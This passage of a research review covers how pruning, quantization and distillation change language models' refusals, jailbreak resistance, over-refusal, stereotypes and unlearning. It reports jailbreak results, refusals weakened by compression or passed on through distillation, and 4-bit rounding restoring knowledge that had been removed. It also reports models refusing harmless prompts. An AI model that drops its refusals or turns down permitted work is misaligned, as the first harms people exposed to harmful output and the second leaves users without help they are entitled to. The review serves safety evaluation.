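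The size of the gain is uncertain because the prompts share ten templates, and a change in how the pruned Llama 2 handled just one of them could account for the whole increase. Two further tests add little evidence. With AdvBench requests in the same templates, the original refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, which left almost no room for improvement, and the 20% version refused 5,706. Hasan and colleagues also ran an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded on four of them against the original, none against the 30% version and four against a 40% version. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the 30% version, but the exact McNemar test for paired results gives 0.125.

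*Compressed but Compromised?* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, found a similar pattern. Removing 10 to 30% of the weights made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and heavier compression made them less resistant.

### Better judgement or more caution?

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that a slightly simpler model relies less on quirks of its training data and copes better with unfamiliar input. They offer three pieces of evidence:

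- In pruned Llama 2, the words of the harmful request paid more attention to one another and less to the surrounding template. This measure peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did.
- The 20% version found the jailbreak templates more surprising than the original did, while its predictions of ordinary text were nearly as good.
- In simple linear regression with strongly correlated inputs, removing 30% of the weights often reduced the error on new data slightly, for example from 1.48 to 1.45.

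The first two observations fit the regularization account, but they also fit over-refusal. If jailbreak templates are unusual inputs for a model, it may start to refuse any request written in that style, even if it is harmless. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B similarly refused more jailbreaks and also more harmless requests that resembled them. The regression result shows that pruning can have a regularizing effect, but not that it had one on Llama 2's refusals.

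Hasan and colleagues checked their pruned models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading. Those tests can't reveal over-refusal, so the results don't settle whether light pruning sharpened the model's judgement or made it more cautious. Putting harmless questions into the same ten templates would distinguish the two explanations, since a model that had only become warier of the templates would refuse more of those questions too.

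Hasan and colleagues do rule out another explanation, that the pruned model tried to help and failed. Their judge sorted replies into refusals, incomplete answers and correct answers, and only refusals counted as resistance. Studies that score how harmful a reply is are more likely to mistake failed attempts for safety. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, compressed three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Pruning a quarter of the weights made two of them look slightly safer, mostly because more of their attempts to comply failed, not because they refused more. The third became slightly less safe.

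### When half the weights are gone

Von Rad and colleagues pruned much more heavily, removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked whether a compressed model that still performs well is also still safe. For 17 combinations of model and method, including quantized and distilled versions, they compared the share of the original's performance that each retained with the share of its safety score. The rank correlation was −0.04, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated. They conclude that performance can't stand in for safety. (They also compressed several reasoning models, but tested those only on mathematics and text prediction.)

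The safety score behind that result averages three tests, covering jailbreaks, over-refusal and plainly harmful requests. The jailbreak test is the weakest because its automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled replies. Some of the published scores also look like copying errors. Three of the four original scores for jailbreaks and harmful requests are exactly 86.97, and the fourth, 90.97, is also the jailbreak score of three pruned versions of Llama.

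On the plainly harmful requests, where the judge agreed with the human on all 13 sampled replies, the results are much more orderly:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Wanda, any pattern | 77.9 | 85.9 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5 | 83.8 |
| SparseGPT, any pattern | 80.1 | 81.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3 | 79.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.1 | 89.4 |

All eight pruned versions refused less often than their originals. For each model and method, the 2:4 version lost more ability and refused less often than the version without the pattern. Across the 17 combinations, the correlation between performance and refusal of plain requests is about 0.83, so models that lost a lot of ability generally lost a lot of refusals too. The finding that performance and safety are unrelated therefore depends on the jailbreak and over-refusal scores.

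Performance is still not a good safety check, because the correlation comes largely from badly damaged models, whereas Kadadekar's worrying cases were quantized builds that had lost hardly any quality. The averaged safety score can also hide a drop in refusals. Von Rad and colleagues report that the Wanda version of Llama, without the 2:4 pattern, kept 100.7% of the original's safety. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9 points, but its other two scores rose enough to offset this.

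The AWQ-quantized builds lost at most 1.6 points and took up about a third of the original's space. *Decoding Compressed Trust* had also found that pruning harms trustworthiness more than quantization does.

### Removing whole layers

Dhoka and colleagues used Block Influence to remove between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They gave each version 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts from XSTest, and counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. One of the researchers labelled 240 replies without seeing the results of this phrase check, and the labels matched those results for 92% of the replies.

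Before pruning, the models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts. Afterwards, they refused between 29% and 51%. Dhoka and colleagues also give a balanced score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of safe prompts answered. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the gap between the refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts, which indicates how well a model tells them apart:

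| Model | Blocks removed | Gap before pruning | Gap after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 66 points | 25 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 46 points | 17 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 48 points | 14 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 70 points | 45 points |

All four models refused less often and became worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. General incoherence probably explains some of this. The same cuts left the models with almost no ability to do mathematics or call other software. A garbled reply contains no refusal phrase, so the program counts it as compliance. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the replies to unsafe prompts were actually harmful. The fall in refusals is therefore well supported, but the increase in danger could be much smaller than that fall suggests.

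### What retraining brings back

Before releasing a model with layers removed, developers usually "heal" it with a short round of fine-tuning. Dhoka and colleagues healed each model on a million tokens drawn from six kinds of example, one of which mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The unpruned model generated the answers, so the pruned model learned to imitate the original.

They compared three ways of dividing up the training data. The first gave each kind of example an equal share. The second gave more to whatever pruning had damaged most. For the third, a planning program ran 21 short trials and chose the mixture that it predicted would restore the most performance overall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mixtures led to very different refusal rates (figures marked "about" follow from the published balanced scores):

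| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 46 points |
| Healed, equal shares | about 99% | 59% | about 40 points |
| Healed, more data for the worst damage | about 68% | 9% | about 59 points |
| Healed, planned mixture | 50% | 6% | 44 points |

With equal shares of data, the healed model copied the original's refusals, including its refusal of half the safe prompts. When the planner chose a mixture with no safety examples, the model refused almost no safe prompts, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell by nearly half. Despite these changes, the balanced score was 73% for the original and 72% for the planned version. SmolLM2 followed the same pattern, refusing 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of safe ones with equal shares, compared with 43% and 8% with a variant of the planned mixture.

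The two rates probably fall together because XSTest's safe prompts are designed to resemble unsafe ones. A model that relies partly on that resemblance will be nearly as likely to refuse "how do I kill a Python process?" as a question about killing a person. Refusal examples make it more likely to refuse both, while examples of ordinary helpfulness make it less likely. A drop in over-refusal could therefore mean that the model has learned to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, or only that it now refuses fewer prompts of both kinds.

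The trade-off may not be fixed, since the second mixture removed most of Qwen's over-refusal while the model still refused about 68% of unsafe prompts. Judging by the damage that Dhoka and colleagues report, safety examples made up roughly 5% of that mixture, compared with 17% when the shares were equal. But the result comes from one model and 200 prompts, and in the other three models this mixture lowered over-refusal by at most 4 points compared with equal shares. More training didn't solve the problem either, because after 4.5 million tokens in equal shares, Qwen still refused 52% of the safe prompts, almost exactly as many as the original model it was learning from.

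## Does a small model inherit its teacher's refusals?

A student model learns to refuse mainly from training data that contain refusals, and it can learn the wrong thing even from those examples. If the data contain only harmless tasks, the student depends on the refusals it had before training, and in most tests it lost some of them.

A tester can compare a distilled student with its teacher and with the same student before distillation. In most of the experiments below, the student was a chat model that already refused harmful requests, so these experiments test whether a student keeps its own refusals as much as whether it acquires the teacher's.

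### Training on replies or on probabilities

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, which needs only the teacher's text.

The other method uses the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Each model first computes a raw score *z* for every candidate. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula that converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

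*T* is a temperature, as in sampling. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the distillation loss is

*L* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the average loss over all positions in the text.

Suppose a teacher receives a harmful request and scores three possible first words for its reply: 4 for "Sorry", 1 for "Sure" and 0 for "Here". At temperature *T* = 1, the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. At *T* = 2, they are 74%, 16% and 10%. The higher temperature gives unlikely words more weight in the loss, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks them.

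### Why harmless data teach so little about refusal

Suppose a teacher refuses a request for a poison recipe with probability 0.99 and its student refuses it with probability 0.60, while both refuse a question about boiling eggs with probability 0.01. If every reply is either a refusal or an answer, the loss is 0.46 on the poison request and 0 on the egg question. If the training data contained only questions like the one about eggs, the average loss would be 0, and training would leave the student's refusal rate on the poison request at 60%. If one prompt in 20 were like the poison request, the average loss would be about 0.023, and training would start to raise that rate toward the teacher's 99%.

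Refusals can disappear for the same reason. Each update that improves the student's answers about eggs also changes weights that help to produce refusals. If the student's refusal rate on the poison request fell from 99% to 60% during training, a loss computed only on harmless questions wouldn't reflect the drop. Researchers call this side effect catastrophic forgetting.

### Harmless tasks in the chat format

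Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the side effect in three students in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. The teachers came from the same model families as the students and had 7 to 9 billion weights. The students trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities.

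They trained each student once with the usual chat markers around the text and once without them. As a control, they also fine-tuned each student on the same data with no teacher. They then tested every version in the chat format. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which each student complied:

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, no markers |
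|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 19.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.0 | 41.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 |

Distillation in the chat format increased harmful compliance in all six comparisons, but the teacher often made no difference. Qwen lost as many refusals when trained without a teacher, and so did Gemma on SORRY-Bench, which suggests that the models forgot how to refuse. The main exception is Llama's result on HarmBench, but it was sensitive to the form of the distillation loss. When Budathoki and colleagues changed the loss, Llama's compliance was about 26.5% in the chat format, only 4 points above the control, and about 12.5% without the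 chat markers, almost the same as before training.

Leaving out the chat markers protected most refusals, but it also removed much of the benefit of distillation. Gemma's answers scored 22.4 for similarity to the reference answers before distillation, 30.2 after distillation in the chat format, and 23.6 after distillation without the markers. Using an equal mix of the two formats brought the score to 29.6, but Gemma then complied with 38.9% of the requests in SORRY-Bench.

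After distillation in the chat format, the cosine similarity between the students' old and new refusal directions was between 0.53 and 0.75. Kadadekar's quantized builds all stayed above 0.97, even those that had stopped refusing many requests. Fine-tuning in the chat format evidently disturbs how a model represents refusal in a way that quantization doesn't.

### Copying a safer teacher's refusals

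Adding harmful prompts to the training data so that the student copies the teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three students on them. On a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1%, a lower rate than any of the students had before training. All three students gave unsafe replies more often after training than before it.

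Zhang, Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with only the teacher's simple refusals. The table shows unsafe replies and scores on a school mathematics test, both in percent:

| Student | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: all replies | Unsafe: simple refusals | Maths: before | Maths: all replies | Maths: simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
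| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Llama's increase from 12.5% to 13.9% isn't statistically significant. The other two increases held up over five training runs each, with averages of 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen. Three larger students with 12 to 14 billion weights also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

One explanation Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer is that distillation amplified the teacher's small failure rate. Imitation alone can't account for the result, since a perfect copy of o1-mini would have given unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the prompts. Amplification would have to raise that rate to 21.6% in Gemma and 8.3% in Qwen, and the paper doesn't isolate a mechanism that would do so. A direct test would remove only the teacher's unsafe replies from the training data.

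They consider forgetting the most important cause, and the drop in mathematics scores shows that the students forgot something. But the content of the teacher's replies must have mattered too. In the run with simple refusals, the students' mathematics scores fell about as much, yet they gave far fewer unsafe replies, and two of them became safer than before training.

A model classified 57% of the replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject at length without giving harmful help. The remaining 10% fitted neither description and included any replies that complied or made no sense. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini gave a long answer that condemned him throughout. The distilled Gemma gave a similarly structured answer but went on to list his ideas and explain why they had appealed to people. A small student may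 copy the form of such an answer without the judgement behind it. It also learns to open its replies with discussion instead of an apology, which matters if refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens.

The run with simple refusals removed both the boundary replies and the teacher's failures, so it can't show which of them caused the damage. Forgetting may still explain part of Gemma's result, because its rate more than doubled even with simple refusals. The other two models' improvement may have come with more over-refusal, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't test.

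Other work suggests that the quality of the safe replies matters. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students still produced harmful replies after training on safe ones from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning in those safe replies often contained risky patterns, such as failing to recognise that the request was dangerous. *ThinkSafe* (2026) got better results on Qwen3-0.6B when the student generated its own refusals than when it learned from a teacher's probabilities. But a teacher's refusals can transfer well. In *SafeSteer* (2026), students learned safety behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but they did not copy this over-refusal.

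### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless data can also pass on a teacher's traits unintentionally. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher that it loves cats, has it continue sequences of random numbers, discards any output that contains anything but numbers, and trains a student on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

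Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not between independently trained models. They argue from theory that if the two models share a starting point, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights moved, so other behaviour shifts too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed shift in its activations that reproduces the teacher's bias.

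Later experiments disagree about when this effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of just a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without a system prompt, close to its 9% before training.

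In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, and between models with different starting weights, training data and sizes. But when the student learned from number sequences, transfer between different models was much weaker. In one model family, 97% of students that shared the teacher's original model showed a stronger preference than any control, compared with 19% of those that differed in both starting weights and data order. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, sharing an original model did not consistently increase transfer.

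Even on harmless text, the teacher's probabilities include small values for words that never appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from one version of the loss, transfer fell sharply. Likewise, the probability that a teacher gives to "Sorry" after a harmless question about eggs could carry a little information about refusal.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested refusal directly in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-weight chat models by varying amounts, collected their answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on those answers. On 100 harmful prompts, the most weakened Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% and its student with 60%. A student of the unmodified teacher complied with 6%. For Llama 2, the figures were 97%, 33% and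 2%.

The transfer ratio is the increase in the student's compliance with harmful prompts divided by the increase in the teacher's. For Qwen, the student's compliance rose from 6% to 60%, while the teacher's rose from 4% when intact to 92%, giving a ratio of 0.61. Llama's students hardly changed until the teacher was badly compromised. When the teacher complied with 45% of the harmful prompts, its student complied with only 5%.

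The students of intact teachers trained on harmless chat answers and kept nearly all their refusals, unlike the students in the experiment by Budathoki and colleagues. Their training answers came from a model identical to the student, so training had little to change. Whether a student forgets its refusals may therefore depend on how much the new answers differ from those it would have written itself.

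These results justify checking a teacher's refusals before using it, even when every training example looks harmless. They are weaker evidence about ordinary distillation for phones, because the teacher and student were the same model. König and colleagues also didn't test a teacher altered to the same degree in an unrelated way, so general disruption could explain part of the effect. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models of different sizes, but only for preferences such as favourite animals, trees and colours.

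### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

DeepSeek released the best-known distilled models that people can run themselves in early 2025. To transfer reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, it fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on text generated by R1.

English-language tests found a loss of safety. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70-billion-weight student with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from. The share of safe replies fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of harmful requests, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to run harmful code. It also fell on two other cybersecurity tests, where both models did badly. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and found the R1 students consistently less safe than their base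 models. The students were among the three most vulnerable of 13 model families when models were ranked by their worst result under several attacks.

The effects were milder in a Chinese-language test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with the chat models they list as the starting points. The average refusal rate on risky questions barely changed, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the average share of harmful replies fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Much of that fall came from a small mathematics model that had given harmful replies to 15.8% of the questions before distillation. The two models that had given no harmful replies before distillation gave a few afterwards (1.3% and 0.9%). Accuracy at identifying risky content fell slightly, from 76.2% to 74.0%.

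The Chinese questions were largely about discrimination and social values, whereas the English tests included cyberattacks and harmful code. Li, Zhen and colleagues also counted a reply as unsafe if only the reasoning before the answer was harmful. Distillation may therefore have made poorly protected models somewhat safer, while making better-protected ones less likely to refuse technical requests.

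The newest models in these tests date from December 2025. No one appears to have published a comparison of a 2026 on-device model's refusals with its teacher's.

### Train small, distil, or quantize something larger?

A device maker with about 1 GB to spare can use a model of 0.5 billion weights at 16 bits or one of 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits. Lin and colleagues compared these options on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, and averaged the four into a trustworthiness score:

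| Model | Trustworthiness (%) | Average without fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama, 0.5B | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| H2O-Danube3, 0.5B | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit AWQ | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit AWQ | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit AWQ | 54.8 | 63.5 |

The 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights clearly beat the smaller ones. But the full score doesn't keep rising with size, because the two larger Qwen models scored very badly on fairness. Fairness seems to be an unreliable guide to overall quality, since a heavily pruned Llama-3.1-8B doubled its fairness score while getting worse on the other three measures. Without fairness, the 1.5-billion-weight model still beats the smaller ones, but by less, and the larger quantized models score slightly higher than it does.

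Lin and colleagues' evidence for distillation is much weaker. They distilled one student, Qwen2.5-3B, from Qwen2.5-7B, and its score rose from 54.9% to 56.5%. The teacher scored 55.2%, so imitating it can't fully explain the student's gain. A 4-bit GPTQ version of the same student reached 56.0% without further training. The study also had no control trained on the same data without a teacher.

None of these scores measures refusal, so the case for quantizing a larger model has to rest partly on other experiments. In those, the smallest models rarely refused to begin with, whereas most 4-bit builds of somewhat larger models kept nearly all of their refusals. Distillation on harmless tasks often removed more refusals than quantization did, so a developer who chooses it would need to add safety training and test the student afterwards. But a larger, more capable model can also do more harm when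 it fails to refuse. Among harmful requests that both the R1 student and Llama 3.3 had answered, Zhou and colleagues found the student's answers more helpful to the person asking.

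## Which other safety properties change under compression?

Compression can change how often a model relies on stereotypes, and 4-bit rounding can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. There is less evidence on truthfulness, tool use and languages other than English. Most research on the safety of compressed models still tests only whether they refuse a single harmful request.

### Stereotypes in multiple-choice answers

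Many bias studies use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Its ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". For example, a question might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them struggled with a phone.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 ambiguous questions to three models at five levels of precision. Each version answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.3. Rath and Maliakkal then took the questions on which the original never chose the stereotype and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer from each compressed build:

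| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Random sampling could explain some of the smaller figures, but not the 3-bit ones. The published averages imply that on questions where the answers changed at 3 bits, the compressed model gave the stereotyped answer in about nine out of ten attempts.

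The table counts only changes towards stereotypes. On questions where the original models had usually chosen the stereotype, stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Across all questions and models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, while "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Answers that named the other group must therefore have risen by about as much as stereotyped ones, from about 6% to 13%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from their pre-training. Their averages better fit the simpler explanation that the models became less likely to answer "unknown" and split the extra answers about evenly between the two groups.

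Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found no general trend towards more bias after quantization. They tested five builds of each of ten models on 13 datasets. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, about equally often in each direction. Even where scores on the BBQ bias benchmark hadn't changed significantly, 13 to 14% of the individual answers had flipped.

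The two studies probably disagree because they read the models' answers differently. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a letter, and the original models mostly chose "unknown", so there were many correct answers that rounding could make wrong. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the wording of each option. By that measure, "unknown" had almost no chance of being chosen and the models were split nearly evenly between the two groups, so rounding could easily switch an answer from one group to the other.

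An unchanged average can also hide changes for particular groups. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. Some large changes will occur by chance because there are so many groups, models and methods to compare. Model size doesn't predict whether biased answers will rise or fall. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), all five quantization methods reduced biased answers in the 135-million-weight SmolLM2 but increased them in the 360-million-weight version.

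### Stereotypes in open-ended replies

Multiple-choice questions may miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping in generated text, even though it narrowed the gap between the probabilities models assigned to stereotyped sentences and to their opposites.

In *QuantiBias*, Emilio Ferrara gave builds of Qwen3.6-27B open-ended requests in eight languages that the model could answer with or without a stereotype. The quantized builds passed the usual checks, refusing 98% of directly harmful requests and choosing the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions. But a judge model from a different family found stereotypes in 23.8% of the 4-bit build's open-ended replies and 26.6% of the 1-bit build's.

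These rates show that a model can pass standard safety checks and still produce stereotypes often. They don't show that quantization is the cause, because the comparison starts at 4 bits and the rate hardly rises from there. Ferrara's second test is better evidence of an effect. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, with about 960 replies per build, the share of biased replies rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% in a nominally 2-bit build. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but it occurred below 4 bits, where other kinds of damage are also more common.

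### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget particular material, such as private data, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for building weapons. One common method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats that text as a rejected answer. With either method, developers usually also protect the model's other knowledge by continuing to train on it or by keeping the model's predictions close to what they were.

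Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning survives rounding. They used models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. With a constraint in place, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The scores for questions about the news articles show the pattern:

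| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Gradient ascent, with further training | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, with predictions kept close | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO, with further training | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO, with predictions kept close | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

At 4 bits, all four unlearned models scored within 5 points of the model that never went through unlearning. AWQ and GPTQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding. A model trained without the articles scored 36.0 at 4 bits, so most of the recovered knowledge came from the articles.

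The explanation lies in the size of the edits. In the worked example from the first section, the 4-bit levels are 0.10 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, both values round to 0.20, and the edit disappears. At 8 bits, the two values become 0.229 and 0.212, so most of the edit survives. If weights are spread evenly between levels, then for edits smaller than the gap,

share of edits that change the rounded weight ≈ size of edit / gap between levels.

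Changing each weight by 0.002 would therefore alter the rounded value of about one weight in 50 at 4 bits and one in three at 8 bits. Developers keep unlearning edits small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, peaks at 0.00001 in the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

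*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, so even a small disturbance can undo it. Adding random errors the size of rounding errors to an unlearned 16-bit model would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the narrow region is the main cause, the knowledge should return after random errors too. Zhang and colleagues' results favour the explanation that rounding removes the edits made during unlearning, since the rounded unlearned models resembled the rounded original both in what they recovered and in how well they did on the knowledge they were meant to keep.

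Larger edits survive rounding better, but they can do more damage to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate and restricted the changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With one unlearning method on the Harry Potter books, this reduced the 4-bit model's score on the forgotten material from 33.7 to 4.8, but it also cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 32.7 to about 0.2. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also attributes the failure to small edits and proposes training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

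Quantization doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one memorisation score for the SimNPO method rose from 0 to 71 after 4-bit quantization, but the scores for RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on unwanted topics, fell slightly. *KUDA* (2026), whose method also works on internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. Its tests included questions about hazardous knowledge, so its results are a reason not to assume that quantization will restore such knowledge whenever it restores copyrighted text.

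### Why distillation can make removal last longer

Distillation can make unlearning more durable if the student starts with random weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. A short period of training on Korean text restored it. They then trained a new model of the same design to imitate the suppressed one. This student learned English from its teacher, but when trained on Korean text it learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher had relearned it, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean.

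Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. Its behaviour became almost identical, but it still relearned Korean quickly because the ability had remained in its weights. For the same reason, distillation into an existing chat model, as in the previous section's experiments, may not remove knowledge that the student already has.

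Training from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partially damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method made removal as durable as retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. When used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, it also slowed relearning, but the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly 5%.

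Lee and colleagues tested resistance to further training, not to quantization. A student trained from random weights would plausibly also hold up better under quantization, because it has no earlier version containing the knowledge that quantization could bring back.

### Truthfulness after pruning

A model can make false statements because it lacks the facts or because its output conflicts with what its activations represent. Researchers look for the second case with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with the pruning method Wanda and trained probes on statements about topics such as cities, inventors and animals. Probes on the pruned model were less accurate than probes on the original across all the datasets.

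The separation between true and false statements changed fairly little from 20% to 50% sparsity and dropped sharply at 65%. By removing fewer weights from selected layers, Fu and colleagues reached 88% accuracy at 50% sparsity. These results measure how well falsehoods can be detected, not how often the model produces them. They matter mainly for using a probe as a safeguard, because pruning can weaken the probe as well as the model.

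Evidence about the replies themselves is limited. Rath and Maliakkal cite an older study in which Llama 2 Chat invented facts noticeably more often at 4 bits but hardly more often at 8 bits.

### Shorter reasoning, tool use and other languages

Writing out reasoning before each answer is slow on a phone or laptop. Developers can shorten the reasoning without making the model any smaller, but the training that does this can alter other behaviour. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy*, compared several ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-8B (all figures in percent):

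| Version | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Accuracy in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| Trained to meet a target length | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| Instructed to be concise | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Less useful tokens removed | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Trained with safety in mind | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

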